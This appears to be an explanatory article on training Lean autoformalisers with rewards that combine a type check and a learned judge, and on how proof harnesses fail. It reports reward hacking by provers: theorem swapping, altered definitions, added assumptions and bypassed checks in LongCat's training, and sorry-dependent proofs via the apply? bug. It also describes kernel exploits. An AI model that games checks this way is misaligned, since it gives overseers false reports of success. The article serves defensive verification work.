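# Rewards that combine a formal type check with a learned judge of meaning

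## Proof assistants, learned judges and reinforcement learning

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of mathematics or program requirements from ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can check. Since 2025 several research groups have trained language models for this task with a two-part reward. The first part comes from a proof assistant, a program for writing statements and proofs formally and checking them by machine. It applies fixed rules and gives zero to any output that is not legal in the formal language. A second language model then grades whether the legal outputs mean what the original text meant, and it makes mistakes.

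### Lean: types, statements and proofs

The best-known systems in this line of work use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that first appeared in 2013. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are older proof assistants. Every expression in Lean has a type, which records what kind of thing it is. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, starts with simple examples: 1 has the type Nat (natural number), true has the type Bool (truth value), and a function can have the type "from Nat to Nat". In the type check, Lean works out the type of a long expression from the types of its parts and reports an error if the parts do not fit, for instance if a definition declared to be a number is given a truth value.

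Mathematical statements also have a type, called Prop, short for proposition. The expression 2 + 2 is a number, while 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5 are both Props. An expression of type Prop is a legal statement, but it isn't necessarily true.

A proof is also an expression, and its type is the statement it proves. In the notation of Lean's textbook, p : Prop means that p is a statement, and t : p means that t is a proof of p. For example, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q, so Lean can check its input and output types as it would for any other function. Checking a proof is therefore also a type check, but one that is much harder to pass than the check on a statement. For instance, 2 + 2 = 5 passes the check as a statement, but Lean's ordinary rules provide no way to build a proof of it.

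Fermat's Last Theorem makes a good first example of a statement, because it is famous and short. It holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. LeanCourse's *S02_Overview*, a page from a course on Lean, defines the statement and then declares a theorem named "hard" that asserts it. With different letters and the two conditions in the opposite order, the theorem fits on one line, without a proof:

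```lean
theorem hard : ∀ (a b c n : ℕ), a * b * c ≠ 0 ∧ n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := sorry
```

| Symbols | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| `theorem hard :` | the theorem named "hard" states that |
| `∀ (a b c n : ℕ),` | for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, |
| `a * b * c ≠ 0` | if a times b times c is not zero |
| `∧` | and |
| `n > 2` | n is greater than 2, |
| `→` | then |
| `a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n` | a to the n plus b to the n does not equal c to the n |
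| `:=` | and here is the proof: |
| `sorry` | (missing) |

The condition that the product is not zero means that none of the three numbers is zero, which matters because Lean's natural numbers include zero. If a translator forgot this condition, the statement would be false, since a = 0 and b = c give 0 + bⁿ = bⁿ, but it would still pass the type check. The type check would reject an error such as `n > 2 ∧ a`, because ∧ ("and") joins two statements and a is a number.

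The example ends in "sorry", a placeholder for a proof that nobody has written yet. The manual of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics in Lean, describes it as a temporary device for stubbing out unfinished parts. Lean's *Axioms* reference page explains that "sorry" relies on an axiom that can prove anything, so a theorem stating that 2 + 2 = 5 also compiles if it ends in "sorry". Lean prints a warning whenever a declaration uses it. The harness, the software that turns Lean's messages into a score, must ignore this warning when the task is to write a statement and treat it as a failure when the task is to write a proof.

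In August 2026, agents running Claude, a language model from Anthropic, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which showed how unequal the two tasks can be. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the humans involved wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, and the proof ran to about 13 million lines with no "sorry" left in it. Lean checked the proof, but not whether the one line really stated Fermat's theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the team used another program to compare that line with the statement already in Mathlib.

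### Translating a problem and proving one

An automatic prover normally starts from a statement that somebody else has written. Lean's *2 + 2 = 4* problem page is a simple example. It shows the theorem with a "sorry" where the proof should go, then lists the AI models that have proved it. The common benchmarks also supply the statements. miniF2F, for example, has 488 formally stated problems from school exercises and contests. A prover cannot make such a problem easier by changing the statement, so the task is done once its proof passes the check. Whoever wrote the formal statement is responsible for any errors in it.

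Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, object that most real problems come in natural language rather than in Lean. Translating them by hand takes expertise and time, so an autoformaliser does it automatically. Given the sentence "no positive whole numbers satisfy…", it must produce the corresponding line of Lean, usually ending in "sorry" in place of the proof, which comes later.

The model now writes the formal statement itself, and Lean cannot check whether that statement is the right one, because the only standard of correctness is a sentence in English or Chinese that Lean cannot read. A faithful translation, one that makes the same claim as its source, and an unfaithful one can both pass Lean's type check. Where a human expert has already translated the problem, one can compare the two versions, but expert translations are scarce and costly to make. This scarcity is a large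 part of the appeal of reinforcement learning here. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained its autoformaliser on 859 problems without any reference translations.

### Reinforcement learning and the group advantage

A language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, choosing each according to probabilities learned in training. In ordinary supervised training, the developer shows the model correct answers and adjusts it to make them more probable. Reinforcement learning can work without correct answers as long as there is a way to score attempts. A reward function gives each of the model's outputs a number, and the training procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable, regardless of why they scored as they did.

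Both *Mathesis* and *FormaRL* use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of G outputs from the current model and scores them, which gives rewards r₁ to r_G. It then subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

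Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result Aᵢ is the group advantage of output i. Training makes the output more likely when Aᵢ is positive and less likely when it is negative. In the basic form, every token of the output has the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model. The standard version penalizes the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, but Huang and colleagues left that penalty out.

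If two of eight attempts at a problem earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each failure about −0.58. With only one success, its advantage would be about +2.65, and with four, each would get +1. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Training therefore strongly reinforces a lone success on a hard problem, and does so just as strongly if the reward function scored it highly by mistake.

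When all eight attempts earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *RePO* (2025) points out. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues had their base model try each candidate problem 14 times before training and dropped the problems on which all 14 attempts got the same score.

### The two-part reward

To score an attempted translation, the trainer needs some measure of meaning. This comes from a learned judge, a language model that reads the source alongside the formal output and grades whether they match. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), for instance, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B vote on whether a Lean statement exactly renders a mathematical problem.

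Any such measure invites reward hacking, in which the reward rises without serving the intended goal. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) used a reward that had a second model translate the Lean back into English and compared the result with the original. In some cases the second model repeated the original sentence, so the Lean earned a perfect score whatever its quality. The reward did not include a check by Lean itself, which the paper names as the most useful next addition.

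With both parts in place, the reward for an output y written in answer to an informal source x is

R(x, y) = V(y) × J(x, y)

Here V(y) is the proof assistant's verdict, 1 if y passes the type check and 0 if it does not. J(x, y) is the judge's grade, which is 0 or 1 in the simplest designs and a number in between in others. Because the two are multiplied, the reward is 0 whenever V is 0, regardless of J. This also saves money, since the harness can run Lean first and call the judge only on outputs that pass. Huang and colleagues use the simplest form of this rule, giving a reward of 1 only when an output passes both tests. Yu and colleagues add the two terms instead of multiplying them.

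V depends only on the output y, while J also depends on the source text x. Yu and colleagues define their two terms the same way, with the problem as an input to the judge but not to Lean. One of the exercises that Huang and colleagues collected asks for a proof that every closed nonorientable surface has a two-sheeted orientable covering space. A model that answers it with "theorem t : 2 + 2 = 4 := sorry" gets V = 1, as it would for the same answer to any other problem. V therefore carries no information about whether the output fits its source, so any reward for matching the source's meaning has to come from J. Training on V alone doesn't reward a model for using the problem, and when Huang and colleagues removed the judge, their model soon gave one simple, irrelevant statement for everything.

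This division of labour carries over to the group advantage. Suppose four of the eight attempts fail to compile and the judge accepts two of the other four, one of which is faithful and one of which is an accepted error, an output that passes every check in the reward and is still wrong. Both get an advantage of +1.73. The two that compile but are rejected by the judge get −0.58, the same as the four that don't compile, even if one of the two is a near miss or a correct translation. If the model improves until all eight attempts compile, V is 1 for the whole group, and the differences in reward and advantage come entirely from the judge. Further training therefore depends more on J as the model gets better at writing legal Lean.

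The design began as a filter for training data. Researchers needed many paired informal and formal statements, so they had models generate them and discarded the bad ones. For Lean Workbook, published in 2024, Ying and colleagues collected contest problems from an online forum, translated them with their own model, and filtered the results by compiling each statement and then asking a language model whether the meaning matched. This produced about 25,200 pairs. Others trained the model further on the pairs that passed such filters and repeated the cycle, a method called expert iteration, which Yu and colleagues credit for the strongest earlier autoformaliser. In 2025, researchers began using the filter as a reward. Yu and colleagues describe their system as, to their knowledge, the first autoformaliser for Lean trained with GRPO, and Huang and colleagues write that they adapted the core of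 their reward from the Lean Workbook filter.

A judge's errors matter more when it supplies a reward than when it filters data. A wrong translation that passes a filter adds one bad pair to the dataset but does not change the model that wrote it. If the translation earns a reward instead, the model becomes more likely to write others like it, and the judge has to assess more of them in the next round of sampling. Judges are also still used as filters. In *MathForm* (2026), a single yes-or-no prompt filters the data, supplies the semantic part of the reward and evaluates the finished model, so a kind of error that the prompt regularly misses can enter the training data, earn reward and then count as a success in the final score.

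## What the proof assistant certifies, and on what conditions

Lean checks a file in several stages. It first parses the text into commands and expressions, and reports an error if, for instance, a bracket is missing. The next stage, elaboration, fills in what the author left implicit. For example, `2 + 2 = 4` doesn't specify the type of its numbers, so Lean takes them to be natural numbers and looks up addition for that type. Elaboration also runs any tactics in the file, which are short commands such as `simp` or `decide` that construct proofs automatically, and writes out the resulting proofs in full.

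Lean then passes the written-out statement and proof to its kernel, the small core that checks them by a fixed set of rules. If a faulty tactic constructs a bad proof, the kernel normally rejects it. Once the kernel has accepted a theorem, a user can have Lean list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof depends on.

The kernel cannot correct a wrong guess by Lean about what a statement means. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) gives the example of a language model that mistypes a variable's name. If the autoImplicit setting is on, Lean assumes that the unknown name is a new variable and adds it to the theorem. The file compiles, and somebody notices the mistake only when they try to prove the statement and find it trivial or impossible. If the setting is off, the file does not compile.

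### Statement gates and proof gates

Let E be the environment, meaning all the definitions, theorems and axioms that a file imports or has already declared. When an autoformaliser submits a statement P that ends in "sorry", a statement gate accepts it if

E ⊢ P : Prop

which reads "given E, P is a legal proposition". When a prover submits a proof t, a proof gate accepts it if

E ⊢ t : P

or "given E, t is a proof of P". Both gates run the same program on similar files, so they are easy to confuse. The harness in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* keeps them apart by its verdicts. Its check on statements returns either SORRY, which here counts as success, or FAIL, and its check on finished proofs can also return PASS. Asking for the SORRY verdict is safer than asking only for an absence of errors, since an empty file compiles without errors too.

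| | Statement gate | Proof gate |
|---|---|---|
| Is P a legal proposition? | Yes | Yes |
| Is P provable from the listed axioms? | Unknown | Yes |
| Is P true? | Unknown | Yes, if the axioms are true |
| Does P mean what the source meant? | Unknown | Unknown |

A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. If a proof fails, P may still be true and provable, because the prover may have written a bad proof. If a statement fails, the translation may be correct except for one misspelled definition name.

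The last row of the table matters most when the same model writes both the statement and the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents worked on a theorem behind MIP∗ = RE, a major result in quantum complexity theory. It explains that a theorem can pass Lean's check while assuming its own conclusion as a hypothesis, because "if P, then P" has a valid proof. The project added five checks for such shortcuts, on top of a review of the mathematics. One compares each theorem's hypotheses with its conclusion and fails the build if they look too similar.

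A prover usually gets its target statement P₀ from somebody else. When it does, the proof gate also requires that the statement proved is still P₀, that the definitions P₀ uses are unchanged, and that the proof uses only axioms from an approved list.

### Axioms and compiled computation

Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a file can declare the target as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* approves three built-in axioms. One makes logically equivalent propositions equal, one allows choosing an element from any non-empty type, and one makes related elements equal when a type is divided into classes. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind "sorry", some part of the argument has no proof.

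A "sorry" elsewhere in the file can cause the same problem. When a theorem ends in "sorry", Lean still adds it to the environment, and later code can cite it as if it had been proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend that benchmarks state open problems with the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check the statement without adding it to the environment.

Many finite claims have a procedure that computes whether they are true. With the ordinary tactic `decide`, the kernel runs this procedure by its own rules. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the procedure to machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer through an additional axiom. This can be much faster, but the result then also depends on the compiler and on any hand-written replacement code in the libraries. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in this larger body of code have produced proofs of False, a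 proposition that has no legitimate proof and from which any statement can be derived.

Honest projects can have good reasons to use `native_decide`. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) analyses tournament play in the Pokémon card game with 2,627 Lean theorems. Its Lean files contain no "sorry" and declare no new axioms, but the main results rely on `native_decide` and therefore on Lean's compiler. A harness that searched only for "sorry" and newly declared axioms would not detect this reliance.

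According to Axiom Math's *verify proof*, `native_decide` left a few fixed names in the axiom list up to Lean 4.28, but from 4.29 the names vary with the theorem. A harness that blocked only the old names would let the new ones through, while a list of permitted axioms would still exclude them. Rute (2025) wrote on the Lean community's forum that `#print axioms` is part of the user interface and may have bugs, so a dedicated checker should compute the axioms independently.

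### The apply? bug

The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. Before Lean 4.20.0, it could leave an internally generated `sorry` in a proof without reporting an error. Lean normally warns about a `sorry` when it adds the theorem to the environment, but a second fault, in how Lean handled the size levels of types, could stop it before that point. Lean then printed neither an error nor a warning, and the kernel never checked the theorem. A harness that counted a proof as successful when Lean printed no errors or warnings therefore rewarded an incomplete proof.

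Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, to this bug. One was for a problem in miniF2F. The other two, from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, were for problems in PutnamBench, a set drawn from a North American university competition.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) later found more. Vamshi and Yang ran the 7-billion-parameter model on all 659 PutnamBench problems, using both independent attempts and a tree search that favours promising lines of proof. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind every proof that compiled and passed the usual scan for "sorry".

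| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems solved before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 appeared to solve five more problems but actually solved one more. With the tree search at 128 attempts, 19 of the 44 apparent solutions depended on `sorryAx`. The search favours branches whose proofs compile, so it could direct further attempts towards false successes, although Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the search. The same audit found no proofs that depended on `sorryAx` from the two other provers they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover.

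Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe Lean 4.9.0 dropping the theorem altogether, while Vamshi and Yang, using Lean 4.15.0, found theorems that existed but depended on `sorryAx`. Listing the named theorem's axioms exposes the problem in both cases, because Lean reports an error if the theorem is missing.

Researchers have good reason to keep using an old version, because a statement written for one version of Lean and Mathlib may not compile under another, or may change meaning when the library revises a definition. Pinning both versions, so that they don't change, keeps scores comparable but also preserves any bugs that later versions have fixed. A pinned harness therefore needs its own protection against known bugs.

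### Loopholes in the harness

Meituan's LongCat team ran into a larger loophole while training its prover. Around step 80, the share of training attempts that passed surged. The harness checked that each file compiled and still contained the target theorem's definition, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem.

The team identified nine kinds of cheating. Some outputs replaced the target with an easier theorem of the same name, or kept its wording and changed the definitions or notation behind it. Others added assumptions that were not in the problem. Still others stopped Lean from reading the relevant part of the file or bypassed its safety checks. The team then wrote a program that converts the Lean code into a tree of its grammatical parts and compares the tree with the original problem. They resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward.

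To measure the effect, they sampled proofs for 1,024 training problems from a model that had continued with the old reward to step 100. Of these, 1,003 compiled and 999 also passed the check on the target theorem, but only 286 (27.9% of the 1,024) passed the new check. A model trained with the repaired reward to step 96 produced fewer proofs that compiled, 715, but 499 (48.7%) passed all the checks. The old reward therefore produced a higher score but fewer valid proofs. The new check is strict and may also reject some harmless code, so its rejections are not an exact count of cheating.

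Other harnesses combine similar precautions. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark in algebra, scans each submission for suspicious keywords, compares its theorem with the original, and only then runs the Lean kernel. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which tests AI agents in Rocq and Lean, also forbids new imports, because an imported file could hide a changed definition. Its harness rebuilds the submission alone in a clean directory and checks the axioms the result depends on.

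Text scans take little compute, but they catch only the tricks their designers thought of. Lean also lets a file introduce new notation, so two theorems with identical text can have different meanings. Comparing the statements after elaboration avoids this problem.

### What comparator checks

The tool Comparator makes this comparison. Lean's developers built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions, and the Lean manual recommends it for proofs that may be deliberately deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. A simpler tool, lean4checker, replays stored proofs through the kernel, which catches some attempts to add unchecked theorems. Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, and lean4checker does not protect against a file that attacks the computer itself.

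Comparator takes two files. The challenge file contains the trusted statement, usually ending in "sorry", and the solution file contains the same statement with a proposed proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool compiles the solution in a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the rest of the system, and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it compares the two statements and every definition they depend on. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs everything through the kernel again.

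These steps cover the conditions on the target, its definitions and the axioms. They should also reject a proof that relies on the `apply?` bug, since the theorem would either be missing from the export or depend on an axiom that is not permitted. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, write that comparator does not address this bug. Proofs that use `native_decide` also fail, because comparator has no access to Lean's compiler.

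Comparator still relies on a correct challenge file, a secure sandbox and a sound kernel. It therefore cannot replace a judge in autoformalisation, where there is no trusted statement to put in the challenge file.

The tool's documentation illustrates the difficulty with challenges that ask the solver to fill in a definition. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and requires a proposition and a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The intended answer is either True or False, but a solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent to itself. Comparator would find a proposition of the right type and a valid proof. According to Reservoir, another verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always check such answers.

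### Faults in the kernel

People found several faults in the kernel itself in the summer of 2026, many with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not vulnerable to it.

A more serious fault followed within days. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. According to the Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the team published a fix one hour after his report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges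 that the exploit also worked against comparator.

One defence is to check each proof with a second kernel, written independently by other people. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page describes one such kernel, written in Rust, and comparator can now run it alongside Lean's own. A false proof must then get past both. The faults of July and August show how much this helps.

| Fixed in | Fault in Lean's kernel | Result with nanoda |
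|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2, 28 July | An incomplete check on certain nested types | Did not share the fault, but had a separate bug |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A wrong answer to whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the same false proof |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Comparisons whose results depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | Did not share the fault |

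In the first case, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and the unrelated bug in nanoda. The second case shows that separately written kernels can also have the same bug. A third checker, lean4lean, probably did not have that bug, according to *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference. The same release replaced an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, because its bugs could in rare cases cause the kernel to produce wrong results.

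Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the three August faults in the table, using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three require deliberately constructed input, so they do not threaten someone who compiles only their own work. The developers added checks to the kernel as a precaution against similar faults. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed one that made Lean's marks of approval appear beside a nonsensical proof.

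For a trainer, these faults matter mainly to a proof gate. A model that only has to write a statement gains nothing from a false proof, because its gate already lets it end any statement with "sorry". A prover does gain from one, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained with reinforcement learning to find any loophole that raises their reward. The known cases in training involve the tactic bug and the harness, which are easier to exploit than the kernel. But AI systems have found kernel faults when people asked them to look, so a trainer cannot assume that a prover will never find one.

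### What "exact" means for a reward

Researchers often call a reward from a proof assistant exact, in contrast to a judge's estimate. For a statement gate, this means that the output y and the environment fully determine the verdict V(y). Scoring the same output twice in the same environment should give the same result, and persuasive comments in the text do not affect it.

In practice, time and memory limits can still make the gate reject a legal output. Until August 2026, even the nesting depth at which the kernel stopped processing an expression varied between computers. *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) introduced a fixed limit that users can adjust.

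The check is also exact only about the property that the harness tests. LongCat's first harness gave a definite answer on whether a file compiled and contained the target theorem, but 713 proofs in the sample from step 100 passed that test and failed the stricter one. With a sound harness, a statement gate is exact about whether P is a legal proposition, and a proof gate is exact about whether P follows from the permitted axioms.

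## Why a well-typed statement can say the wrong thing

Mathematicians know the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" as the extreme value theorem. A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and contains its own boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. On such a set, a continuous function cannot keep approaching a highest value without ever reaching it. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give three translations of the sentence into Lean. In slightly tidied notation, they are:

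```lean
-- Version A
theorem max_A {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry

-- Version B
theorem max_B {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry

-- Version C
theorem max_C {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty)
    {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
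    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry
```

All three pass the type check. The hypotheses hK, hne and hf are that K is compact, that K is non-empty and that f is continuous on K. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∈ means "in". Version A therefore means that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y of K, which is also what the sentence means.

Version B leaves out the hypothesis that K is non-empty. The empty set is compact but has no point where f could reach a maximum, so version B is false.

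Version C has all the hypotheses but swaps "there exists an x" and "for all y". It means only that for each y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y). Since x may now depend on y, one can always choose x = y. Version C is therefore true of every function on every set, even when the function has no maximum.

One way to look for such mistakes is to have a prover attempt both the statement and its negation. The empty set is a counterexample to version B, so a capable prover can prove its negation. Version C has a one-line proof, `fun y hy => ⟨y, hy, le_refl _⟩`, which picks x = y and uses f(y) ≤ f(y).

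| Version | Faithful | True | What a capable prover finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | A proof |
| B | No | No | A refutation |
| C | No | Yes | A proof |

A and C get the same result, so the search doesn't distinguish them. Someone who read the proof of C might notice that it uses none of the three hypotheses. That is only a hint, since authors sometimes include assumptions their theorem doesn't need.

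### What counts as faithful

A faithful formal statement makes the same claim as its informal source. Mohammad and Sheikh try to make this exact without naming a single correct translation. For each sentence N, they imagine all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing it, with a probability attached to each. A candidate F is then ε-faithful if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε

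where I is one of the accepted statements, drawn at random, T is Lean with Mathlib, and ε is a small tolerance. In words, F must be provably equivalent to nearly all the accepted translations.

For theorems, this test is too easy to pass, because proving F and I separately is enough to prove that they are equivalent. Versions A and C are both theorems, so they are provably equivalent, and the formula counts C as faithful. It would count 2 + 2 = 4 as faithful too. In their experiments, Mohammad and Sheikh give Lean at most 30 seconds per test, which makes it harder to prove a deep theorem from scratch, but the definition has no such limit. They start from a sounder standard, which is whether competent mathematicians would accept F itself as an expression of N, with the same objects, assumptions and conclusion.

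By that standard, a sentence can have several faithful translations. Version A uses a function defined on all real numbers and requires continuity only on K, but a translator could also use a function whose domain is K. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate exercises. Its first version defined "perfect set" explicitly because Mathlib did not yet have a definition, and a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician working on paper would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone must first prove that they are equivalent. A check that required identical text would reject faithful translations.

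The source may also be ambiguous. The sentence about maxima omits the word "non-empty", but version A is still faithful because mathematicians take that condition for granted. The sentence also does not specify what kind of set it is about. Version A is the natural reading in a first course on real analysis, but in a topology textbook it would cover only a special case.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them open problems, and sorts the errors found in it by origin. Either the translator gets a clear source wrong, the source leaves out a detail that Lean needs, or the source is not what its author intended. Contributors had fixed 291 errors, at least 83% of which came from the translation alone. Erdős Problem 978, which asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by any prime power of a certain size,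 was underspecified. Attempts to write it in Lean showed that it needed several extra conditions, which the informal version now includes.

A Lean statement can also express an assumption through a variable's type instead of a hypothesis. A theorem about n : ℕ+ needs no hypothesis that n > 0, because ℕ+ contains only positive whole numbers. Anyone who checks only the hypotheses could wrongly report that this condition is missing.

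The choice of type can also decide whether a statement is true. Mohammad and Sheikh discuss the sentence "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective". It claims that if a map between groups preserves the group operation and sends only the neutral element to the neutral element, then it never sends two elements to the same place. One translation declared a monoid instead of a group. Every element of a group has an inverse, but elements of a monoid need not, and the monoid version of the sentence is false. One counterexample maps the natural numbers with addition to the set {0, 1} with "maximum" as its operation, sending 0 to 0 and every positive number to 1. This map preserves the operation and sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. A test of provability could therefore detect the change of type, although Mohammad and Sheikh class it as a difference of convention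 that such tests cannot detect, and so add a separate comparison of the types to flag it.

### When the source is false

If the source is false, a faithful translation must be false too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty step from "a > b and b > c" to "c > a". A faithful translator keeps "c > a", and Lean can then show that the step is wrong. If the translator writes "a > c", Lean accepts a correct step that isn't in the source. This matters most when people use Lean to check an argument, because the translation hides the kind of mistake they are looking for.

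Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a translation that compiles can be unfaithful. In error induction, a valid source becomes a false formal statement, as in version B. In silent correction, an invalid source becomes a true formal statement. Semantic drift covers the remaining cases, where the formal statement has the right truth value but a different meaning, as in version C.

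A prover can detect error induction and silent correction if someone already knows whether the source is valid, but it cannot detect semantic drift. The paper's extreme example is a translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid source and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. Every output has the right truth value but keeps almost none of its source's meaning.

To measure the two detectable failures, the team took 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free. They used a language model to alter each step so that it was wrong, then had eight systems translate both versions. A prover tried to prove or refute every translation. All four specialised autoformalisers often turned wrong steps into provable statements. Goedel was the best of them at keeping correct steps correct, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. The four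 general-purpose models made fewer. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training towards correct Lean proofs teaches the specialised systems to repair what they translate.

One silent correction came from Kimina, another specialised system. The step involved a number x with 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration had replaced a correct 45 with 51. Kimina treated x as a real number in the original step but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies this hypothesis, so any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one.

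These tests give only a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because a prover may fail to prove or disprove a statement and because it misses semantic drift. The tests also depend on the altered steps being wrong. Three language models judged 97.8% of these steps wrong on average, and human checks largely agreed.

Adding "non-empty" to the sentence about maxima also makes a literally false claim true, but it only states a condition that competent readers already assume. Replacing "c > a" with "a > c" is a silent correction, because nobody reads the first as the second. Where readers would disagree, the right translation depends on its purpose. In *Formal Conjectures*, a statement that copies a mistake in its source counts as wrong, because the collection is meant to contain the problems mathematicians intended to pose, but someone checking an argument needs the mistake preserved. A trainer has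 to decide which purpose a reward should favour, because the two call for different outputs when the source is flawed.

### Omitted conditions and missing parts

Most of the following examples come from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who collected faults in published benchmarks. If a translator drops a hypothesis, the theorem has to hold in more cases and may be false. In one competition problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require the points to be distinct. The statement was therefore false, because if all 997 points are in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

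A stronger claim can also remain true. An exercise in ProofNet concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, and its Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem holds without this condition, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that the condition is needed. The Lean version is therefore more general than the exercise, and a proof of it would also settle the exercise.

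Omitting a condition has the opposite effect when the condition restricts what the solver must find. Another exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime factor p of 312. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so a solver can take p = 1 and get the subgroup containing only the identity element, which is always normal.

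Translators also leave out whole parts of a problem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F contain only the inequality. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, found a similar gap while translating theorems from research papers. Everything in the Lean file was correct, but it contained only one direction of the original theorem, which was an equivalence ("P if and only if Q").

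### Numbers that behave differently in Lean

Lean's arithmetic gives an answer even where ordinary mathematics does not. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. Mathlib also sets any number divided by zero, and the square root of any negative real number, to 0. *FormalRx* (2026) classifies the resulting faults as implementation errors, in which a statement has the intended meaning when read as ordinary mathematics but computes something different in Lean.

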